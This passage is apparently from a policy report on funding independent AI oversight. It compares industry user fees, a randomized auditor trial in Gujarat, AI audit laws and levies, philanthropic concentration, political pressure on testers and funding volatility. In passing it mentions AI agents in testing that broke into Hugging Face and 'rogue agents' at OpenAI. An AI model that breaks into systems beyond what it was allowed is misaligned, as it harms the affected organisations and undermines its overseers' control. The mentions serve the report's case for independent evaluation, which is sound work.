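Companies can also move faster than governments. METR's team was inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI named its assessors about nine weeks after Altman's. The US testing center was still waiting for new money in December. If AI systems continue to improve as quickly as METR estimates, a year's delay could mean testing models that are no longer in use.

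Making AI companies pay for safety work puts some of the cost on the people who create the risk and profit from it. If taxpayers or philanthropists pay instead, they are in effect subsidizing the product. METR gains independence by refusing company money, but this leaves its donors to pay for checking some of the richest companies in the world.

These are strong reasons for companies to fund safety work and give outsiders access, but much weaker reasons for them to choose their examiners, approve which employees may speak or decide alone what to redact. Protecting trade secrets and dangerous details justifies some control over publication, but someone outside the company could rule on disputed redactions. Drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration without choosing who reviews their drugs. A law requiring fees or audits could likewise have AI companies pay for reviews without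 choosing the reviewers.

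## Can AI companies pay without choosing who checks them?

Several American industries already pay for their own oversight under laws that give them no say in who inspects them. A company that dislikes a finding can't withhold the money in response. Four of these arrangements differ in who sets the charge, who holds the money and who spends it, and critics have found faults in each of the four.

### Four industries that pay for their own oversight

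The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress first ordered this in 1990 and rewrote the rules in 2019. Each year Congress appropriates the NRC's budget, a little under $1 billion, and the NRC works out how much each company owes. An operating power reactor pays a flat annual fee of about $5 million. Companies also pay more than $300 an hour for the NRC's work on their applications and inspections. The fees go to the Treasury, not to the inspectors the NRC stations at every plant.

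In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC did not explain its fee calculations clearly enough. Reactor owners complained that whenever a plant closed, the remaining plants had to cover its share of the fees, and the 2019 law capped the annual fee. A 2024 law cut the hourly rate by more than half for companies developing advanced reactors, since they pay fees for years before they earn anything.

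The NRC's inspector general made a more serious criticism. In late 2001 the staff let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for several weeks past the date they had wanted it to shut for an inspection. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor. The inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early. The fees probably had little to do with the delay, but a regulator can worry about a company's finances even when the company has no control over the regulator's budget.

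Drug companies have more influence over how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses their money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they pay a fee when they apply to sell a new drug and a yearly fee for their approved products. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The law sets the total by a formula, the FDA calculates the individual fees, and Congress releases the money in the FDA's annual appropriation. Fees cover about two-thirds of the drug program's budget. The FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum, so Congress can't simply replace taxpayers' money with the industry's.

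The law needs renewing every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with industry groups over what the fees will pay for and how fast the agency will work. Drug companies therefore help set their reviewers' deadlines, though they don't choose the reviewers. For the first ten years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed this using their own data.

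The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit company accounts. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The board draws up its own budget, which was just under $400 million in 2025, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve it. Most of the money comes from an "accounting support fee" on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value. The board holds the money itself and doesn't need Congress to appropriate it. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that has failed to pay the fee. Fines pay for scholarships for accounting students, so the board gains no money by imposing them.

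In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 defective audits that the board's inspectors had found at the four largest US firms. The board had fined those firms $6.5 million in all. Some of the board's staff also tipped off KPMG, one of the four, about which of its audits would be inspected. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case. The board's secure budget did not make it strict or stop its staff from helping a firm they inspected.

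The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays mainly for cleaning up spills and compensating victims, not for inspection. Congress financed it with a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, most recently 9 cents a barrel. The money goes into a Treasury fund managed by a Coast Guard office, which can spend up to $50 million a year on emergencies without waiting for Congress. The office then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill, but the law often limits what they owe. The GAO warned in 2007 that this left the fund exposed to the cost of major spills. The tax has lapsed several times. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service decided that the tax did not apply to oil from tar sands, although the fund could still have to pay for cleaning up a tar-sands spill.

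| Charge | Who sets it | Who holds the money | Who spends it | A criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC fees | The NRC, within limits set by Congress | The Treasury | The NRC, from its appropriation | The remaining reactors pay more when one closes |
| FDA drug fees | Congress by formula, after talks between the FDA and industry | The FDA's account | The FDA, once Congress releases the money | The industry bargains over deadlines |
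| PCAOB support fee | The board, with SEC approval | The board | The board | Few penalties for bad audits |
| Oil spill tax | Congress | A Treasury trust fund | The Coast Guard and other agencies | Lapses, and an exemption for tar-sands oil |

The PCAOB's fee pays for checking auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The board's record therefore doesn't show what would happen if companies stopped choosing their auditors.

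### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

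To see whether different incentives would produce more honest reports, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

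1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, whatever the report said. In the first year this was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
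4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end, the engineers also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those plants' auditors reported 7% of readings for particles in smoke above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, where a plant would appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean, but the engineers found 19% in that range.

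Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. It also reduced the average gap between auditors' pollution readings and engineers' measurements by about 70%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants they were assigned than at plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

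About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better information helped mainly where the regulator was willing to act on it. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

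The trial has several limits:

- The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered.
- A few extremely dirty plants had a large effect on the average. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.
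- About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, under either system, and some false reporting continued.
- Two years may be too short to see the engineers start colluding with the auditors.
- The central pool was money that the researchers had raised for the study. The trial tested separating auditors from the plants they audit, but not a levy on the plants.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive. They knew of no other market, in any country, where the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported making American companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

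### Who will hire the AI auditors?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

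The accord is voluntary, and it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could choose an auditor that also sells it other services, and none of the four layers includes publishing what the auditor finds. The auditor also checks only whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether they are good enough.

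Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer still hires and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer and auditor can't have any other financial interest in each other.

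The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public gets only a "high-level summary," which the developer must post within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of that work is checking whether the developer follows a safety plan it wrote itself.

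California regulates AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one on how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and the other creating a state register of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The June version of the register bill barred auditors from accepting a job from a company while auditing it and from taking on audits where they had a conflict of interest. It also let the state remove auditors who broke the rules and refer them to the attorney general, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, a California news site.

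A year earlier, the bill covered only audits that another state law required, and it required auditors to pay the state an enrollment fee, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If the final law kept that scope, the register will have little effect on frontier AI companies until California requires them to be audited.

| | White House accord | Illinois law | California register | Gujarat's new system |
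|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Only if another law requires it | Yes |
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company | The company, from the register | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor? | The company | The company, regardless of the result | The company | A central pool |
| What keeps the auditor honest? | Its reputation and the board committee | Rules on competence and independence | Rules, and possible removal from the register | Random checks, and later pay for accuracy |

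The Illinois and California laws resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The old system also had compulsory audits, certified auditors and the threat of decertification, yet auditors routinely wrote false reports. AI auditors may behave better because there are few of them, their reputations matter, and once a model is on sale, outsiders may discover faults they missed. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in a market with few auditors, but warn that it has not been enough in American finance.

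The two state laws together contain several parts of a better system. Illinois requires an audit and access to evidence, and California has a list of approved auditors. Neither law creates a public body to assign auditors from the list and pay them from a common fund.

Copying Gujarat's approach exactly would be difficult. An AI auditor may need months to understand a company's systems, so each assignment should last several years. Few organizations have the skills, and some of those would have to decline because of ties to the company. Their tests are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements, since two honest testers can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A regulator could start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether the company kept a safety monitor running or did the tests it promised.

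### What rate would raise $100 million?

A levy, a compulsory charge on the whole industry, could fill a common fund. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISSI without providing the money. The leading developers don't report their AI revenue on a common basis, but if it totaled $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise the $100 million.

Exempting each company's first $500 million of revenue from the levy would help small firms at little cost to large ones. Suppose that five companies earn $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. Without the exemption, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, including $40 million from the largest company and $2 million from the smallest. With it, the levy would apply to $97.5 billion, so the rate would have to rise to about 0.103% to raise the same amount. The smallest company's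 bill would fall to about $1.5 million, and the largest company's would rise by about $500,000.

Revenue isn't the only possible base, as the table shows. The Anthropic rows assume, unrealistically, that Anthropic pays the whole bill.

| Base | Size | Rate that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' AI revenue, assumed | $100 billion a year | 0.1% |
| The same, if revenue were half as large | $50 billion a year | 0.2% |
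| Anthropic's compute spending, at its pace in the first half of 2026 | $17.9 billion a year | 0.56% |
| Anthropic's market value when it went public | $1.5 trillion | 0.007% |
| All the revenue of Google's parent company in 2024 | About $350 billion a year | 0.03% |

What a levy is charged on matters more than its rate. The oil spill tax, for example, exempts tar sands. A levy on total revenue would charge Google for its advertising sales, while a levy on AI revenue would miss Safe Superintelligence, which isn't selling anything yet. A levy on compute would cover Safe Superintelligence and would also be closer to the risk, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing and earned no revenue. But companies would have a reason to underreport their compute, so the government would need a way to check.

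A levy would pay for oversight, but it would not make precautions more profitable. The company in the earlier example that declined the $200 million precaution would owe the same levy whether or not it removed the risk. It would take the precaution only if the auditors' findings had consequences, as they did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat.

### Objections to a levy

Companies could pass the cost on to customers. A 0.1% charge would add 2 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, or $100 to a business's $100,000 annual bill. That seems fair if the alternative is charging taxpayers who don't use the product. Companies would have better grounds to complain about the cost of the audits and any changes they lead to, which could be far higher.

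The largest firms could also gain from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. A percentage levy does little to disadvantage smaller firms, but flat fees and hourly charges can, as the developers of new reactors found. An annual audit also has fixed costs, which are easier to bear for a company with $40 billion in revenue than for one with $600 million. Illinois's $500 million threshold protects companies below it, but gives those just under it a reason to stay there. A fund that paid for both the regulator and the audits would help, because each company would contribute according to its size instead of the cost of its own audit.

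The harder problem is that a regulator might come to depend on the industry's growth. Suppose it is deciding whether to block a model that brings in a quarter of the industry's $100 billion in revenue. If the law fixes the rate at 0.1%, blocking the model would cost the regulator $25 million of its $100 million budget. If the law fixes the total instead, the regulator would still get $100 million, and the rate on the remaining revenue would rise to about 0.13%. The PCAOB works much this way, setting a budget and then dividing the bill. But a fixed total doesn't grow with the industry, so somebody has to revise it.

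Either way, a handful of companies would pay most of the bill, and they would probably want something in return. The FDA renegotiates its fees with industry every five years, which gives companies an obvious opportunity to ask for concessions. A permanent law would remove that opportunity. Congress could also copy the FDA rule that ties the fees to a minimum public contribution, so that it could not stop funding CAISI itself and rely on the levy. Such rules have limits, since the NRC's staff were reluctant to close the Davis-Besse plant even though it had no control over their pay.

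## Are philanthropists and governments more independent than companies?

A levy would take the choice of examiner away from AI companies and give it to a government, which has political interests. Philanthropists have interests too, and some of the largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Governments and philanthropists have one advantage over the companies because they don't earn their money by selling AI models. But one couple supplies most of the philanthropic money, and officials can withhold a government tester's findings.

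### One funder's share

The eight funders with 2025 figures in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety that year. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of that, or 72%, and Longview Philanthropy came second with 11%. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of each funder's share, is about 0.54 for this group. Dividing 1 by the index gives 1.8, so the funding was about as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two funders of equal size.

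The 72% is approximate. Excluding Coefficient's fund for catastrophic risks in general, the share drops to 67%. Counting private donors would lower it further, and counting Coefficient's unlisted grants would raise it.

Separate funds can also have the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. They also offered money for the first round of Lightcone Commons, about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it. Applicants who try a second fund after a rejection may therefore be asking for the same person's money.

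A dominant funder affects the field even when it makes sensible decisions. By early 2025 Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of money, had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Other funders can probably make up the loss when a funder with 5% of the money drops a topic, but they would have to abandon much of their own work to do the same for the funder with about 70%. Coefficient itself has called for more funders with different views.

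### Who owns shares in the companies?

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million and was announced in May 2021. The investors Anthropic named also included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic supplied about 85% of the money in the bulletin for 2025. The field's donors and Anthropic's first backers therefore overlap closely, though the 2021 list doesn't show who still owns shares.

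Moskovitz's stake has attracted the most attention. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8% of the company. That would be worth up to $12 billion at Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, ignoring any dilution by new shares. A 10% fall in the share price could then cost the nonprofit $1.2 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

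The writer Kevin Bass claimed in September 2026 that this wealth compromises METR's evaluations of Anthropic. He said that rising Anthropic shares fund the foundations that support METR, and that METR's reviews are suspiciously positive. Protos did not check the claim. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Moskovitz said that they were all in "our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. That answers the charge of personal profit, but outsiders still don't know which nonprofit has the shares or whether it funds anyone who examines Anthropic.

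The claim that the reviews are too kind is weaker, because some of METR's conclusions were unflattering to Anthropic. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research supported a former researcher's warnings about the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). METR also suggested that Anthropic might have crossed the company's own warning threshold.

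Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent people in AI safety broke with the company before its listing. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

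If Anthropic's early investors were trying to buy the field's loyalty, they don't seem to have succeeded. But public critics are easier to count than people who kept quiet to protect a grant. Tallinn also doesn't fit a simple story of capture, because his stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which would probably reduce the value of any AI shares he owns.

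The conflict of interest is much clearer at the OpenAI Foundation. Most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which it also controls, and most of its directors sat on the company's board when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. A grant from the foundation to study OpenAI's models would therefore be closer to a company grant than to a gift from an outsider. As of November 1, 2026, AI safety researchers had no way to apply to the foundation for grants, so its staff decided whom to approach.

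### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's IPO could make its founders and employees the largest donors in the field. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

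Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as everyone in the bulletin gave combined in 2025.

Donors like these could shape research without giving anyone instructions. People who made their fortunes at Anthropic tend to believe a careful company can build powerful AI safely. They may prefer to fund technical research that such a company can use rather than campaigns to stop it, and some people in the field already worry about this. A researcher who hopes for their money may also hesitate to criticize Anthropic.

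In an interview reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals and said Coefficient lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Coefficient and Anthropic have close social ties. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient and has since left it and joined Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

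### Giving the shares away or refusing the money

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies instead of making grants. On October 22, 2026, it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in those companies and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. According to Manifund, the policy is meant to prevent Coefficient from having a financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants could affect. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to the malaria charity's website.

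This removes the direct interest, but an indirect one could remain because Coefficient also gives the charity cash. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million for it as part of a joint grant. Suppose the charity's AI shares rise in value by $50 million. Coefficient could give it $50 million less the following year and spend that money elsewhere, leaving Coefficient about as well off as if it had kept the shares. It would have to choose to do this, and the gain could only pay for other charitable work, so the temptation is much smaller than an owner's. The policy's effect on older holdings is less clear, because the nonprofit with the Anthropic shares hasn't been publicly named and outsiders can't tell whether the policy covers it.

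The Astralis Foundation does not accept gifts from major AI companies, their employees, or governments and political parties active in AI policy, and it says that no single donor dominates. A rule that covered only employees would not exclude an outside investor with a large holding in an AI company. The ban will also cost Astralis more in lost donations as Anthropic's staff begin to give.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

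The Survival and Flourishing Fund does more than most foundations to separate the donor from the choice of grants. It recruits outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* identifies nine of that year's twelve, and the other three chose to remain anonymous. The process works roughly like this:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with different amounts of money.
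2. The recommenders compete to persuade the funders that their judgments are the best.
3. The funders decide how much money to put behind each recommender.
4. Software combines these choices into a list of proposed grants, which the funders can still change.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had two funders for the first time, Tallinn and Moskovitz, and three tracks, each with its own recommenders. The fund planned to give the main track the largest budget, but the freedom track, for work that protects human freedom, received more than the other two combined. This comparison excludes an artificial recommender that presumably averages the human ones.

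| Track | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness | About $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Artificial "mean" recommender | No estimate | $10.4 million |

The freedom track's total was almost eight times the top of its estimate. Exceeding the estimate may have been a good decision, since it was only a guide and the funders may have liked the applications. But it shows how much two donors can change a field's priorities within a few months. An organization that had chosen its projects to suit the published budgets would have misjudged where the money would go.

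In September Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund, acknowledged that the round had caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators". The company had refused to process some grants that the recommenders supported. It said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

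Few people would object to the first rule. The second is much vaguer and poses a greater risk to campaign groups than to laboratories. A group that calls for a ban on advanced AI has to judge how angry it can sound without risking its funding, and it may soften its message without being asked.

The company had also asked nine outside organizations to review 30 to 35 of the proposed grants. It has named four of them, including FAR.AI, which has received money from the fund. The company says the panel only advises and that its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants. On October 3, the fund withdrew its recommendation for researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

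A donor can reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements he finds offensive, and the fund did so openly, whereas a company that drops a contractor rarely explains why. But people the fund turns away may struggle to find an independent funder. Lightcone Commons might take them, but it has the same two main donors as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and two of its evaluators were recommenders there in 2025.

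In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from one of the fund's rounds called the process slow and unpleasant for applicants and evaluators, but thought the grants were moderately good and probably produced more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. The fund also has a faster route, in which about 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away on their own judgment. The money still comes from very few donors, but an applicant needs to convince only one of the 40.

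### The case for philanthropists

Tuna argued in an interview with Stanford PACS, a center that studies philanthropy, that donors are free to act under uncertainty because they don't have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders. Her argument holds for AI safety, which Coefficient was funding long before most politicians had heard of it. But nobody can dismiss a donor who uses that freedom badly, the way voters can dismiss a minister.

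Berger's defense is more practical. He told Smith that government would not move as fast as donors, and that companies should not regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds and which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Berger says that groups like it would not exist without philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* accepts that the money made the investigation possible, but warns that the next large donations will come from shareholders in the companies under examination. Berger has also said, according to KSL, that he doesn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy, but it already plays one in AI safety.

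### Political pressure on public programs

Government testers don't depend on AI shares, but they answer to politicians. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISSI, the US testing center, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes.

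The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. It still issues general guidance, so what's missing seems to be mainly the results that could embarrass a company. There may be innocent reasons, since some tests are classified and the center has lost staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center. Outsiders, much like readers of Anthropic's redacted reports, can't see what was left out.

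Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps better funded. That is plausible, since a president's staff can defend a budget request, and the White House had already asked Congress for more money for the center. If Congress agrees, the center could have a larger budget but less freedom to publish.

Britain's AI Security Institute has faced a milder form of political influence. When it was renamed in 2025, its remit narrowed to exclude bias and freedom of speech, though Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change. The institute had always focused on severe risks and has continued to publish research, so the practical effect may have been small. Still, a minister could rule out subjects by announcement, just as Coefficient can stop funding a topic, and researchers on the excluded subjects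 had to seek support elsewhere.

Political pressure has done more damage in biodefense. In April 2020 the health department removed Rick Bright as head of BARDA. Bright said he was punished for resisting pressure to promote chloroquine drugs, which President Trump favored, as a COVID-19 treatment. The department denied it. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, found reasonable grounds to believe the removal was retaliation.

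In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the technology did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine scientists disagreed and pointed out that mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to make in a pandemic. Although BARDA had a founding law, a budget line and expert staff, one political appointee could still decide which science it paid for.

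### Safeguards that work whoever pays

Publishing a list of grants is the easiest safeguard. Outsiders know how far the freedom track exceeded its estimate only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its recommendations. They can't check the OpenAI Foundation, or the companies and donors behind the UK's Alignment Project, in the same way. But a list of grants leaves out blocked applications. The fund could also publish how many grants its recommenders supported but its managers stopped, with a reason for each, without naming the applicants.

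Having several funders helps only if they are separate. Suppose a laboratory has five donors who each pay a fifth of its budget, and three of them made their money from Anthropic shares. If the laboratory offends Anthropic's founders and early investors, it could lose 60% of its income, even though its accounts list five separate donors. Grantees and funders could ask where each donor's wealth comes from. Having different types of funder gives better protection, because a minister and an AI shareholder are unlikely to object to the same finding.

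Protected publication is the strongest of the three because it works even when there is only one funder. The Government Accountability Office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general are both publicly funded, but the law requires them to report what they find, and both have criticized the commission. Only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. Inspectors general have less protection. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

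A similar rule could apply to any AI evaluator. Its contract or grant could let it publish after a fixed period, redacting only what an outside referee agrees is secret. For CAISSI, Congress could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless a named official certifies in writing that the results must remain secret. The official might still give a bad reason, but Congress could question them about it.

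## How stable is each source of money?

A law that protects an evaluator's right to publish doesn't help if the evaluator runs out of money. Total government funding for biodefense and AI testing has generally been steadier than philanthropic giving. But governments can cancel individual contracts even when the total stays steady, and some of the recent change in philanthropic funding has been growth.

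### A measure of volatility

One simple measure of volatility is the standard deviation of a payer's yearly funding divided by its mean. The standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical year lies from the average. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare a $40 million fund with a $1 billion agency. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million, $41 million, $35 million and $64 million in the years from 2023 to 2026. The calculation goes like this:

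1. The mean is $43.25 million.
2. The four years differ from it by –10.25, –2.25, –8.25 and +20.75.
3. The squares of those differences average about 152.
4. The square root of 152 is about 12.3, so the standard deviation is $12.3 million.
5. Dividing 12.3 by 43.25 gives about 29%.

The yearly figures for UK AISI in DSIT (2025) are £66 million in the first year and £60 million in each of the next four. Their mean is £61.2 million and their standard deviation is £2.4 million, so the volatility is about 4%.

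The gap between 29% and 4% exaggerates the difference in stability, because 29% is the volatility of what a fund gave and 4% is the volatility of what a UK department intends to spend. Much of the fund's figure also comes from one good year, 2026, without which it would be 9%. The fund still has three smaller rounds to announce for 2026. If they totalled $9 million, its volatility would rise to about 35%, although its grantees would be better off. The UK figure ignores inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026-27.

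NASA's planetary defense budget was about $156 million in 2021, based on the American Institute of Physics's description of a $197 million request for 2022 as a 26% increase. NASA planned to spend $166 million in fiscal 2022 (NASA, 2022) and $135.5 million in fiscal 2023 (NASA, 2023). The final figure for 2024 was $296.7 million (NASA, *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*, 2025). For biodefense, Congress provided $950 million for BARDA and $820 million for Project BioShield in 2023. Those amounts rose to $1.015 billion and $825 million in 2024 and stayed the same in 2025 (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2025).

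| Payer and years | Yearly figures, in millions | Volatility | Largest one-year fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023–2026 | $33, $41, $35, $64 | 29% | 15% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–2026 | About $5.5, $5.5, $1.2, $0.7 | About 70% | About 78% |
| UK AISI, 2025-26 to 2029-30 (plan) | £66, then £60 for four years | 4% | 9% |
| NASA planetary defense, 2008–2019 | From $3.3 to $157 | 104% | 1% |
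| NASA planetary defense, 2021–2024 | $156, $166, $135.5, $296.7 | 34% | 18% |
| BARDA, 2023–2026 | $950, $1,015, $1,015, $1,050 | 4% | None |
| Project BioShield, 2023–2026 | $820, $825, $825, $850 | 1% | None |

The longer NASA series, from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), has the highest volatility in the table, but this measure counts growth as instability. The budget fell only once in those 12 years, by half a million dollars. The largest one-year fall is a better guide to the risk facing people who run a program.

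The table leaves out Coefficient Giving because its public list of grants is incomplete and changes. Within two weeks in autumn 2026, the 2025 total for one of its two relevant funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund thinks Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

### When a donor fails or leaves

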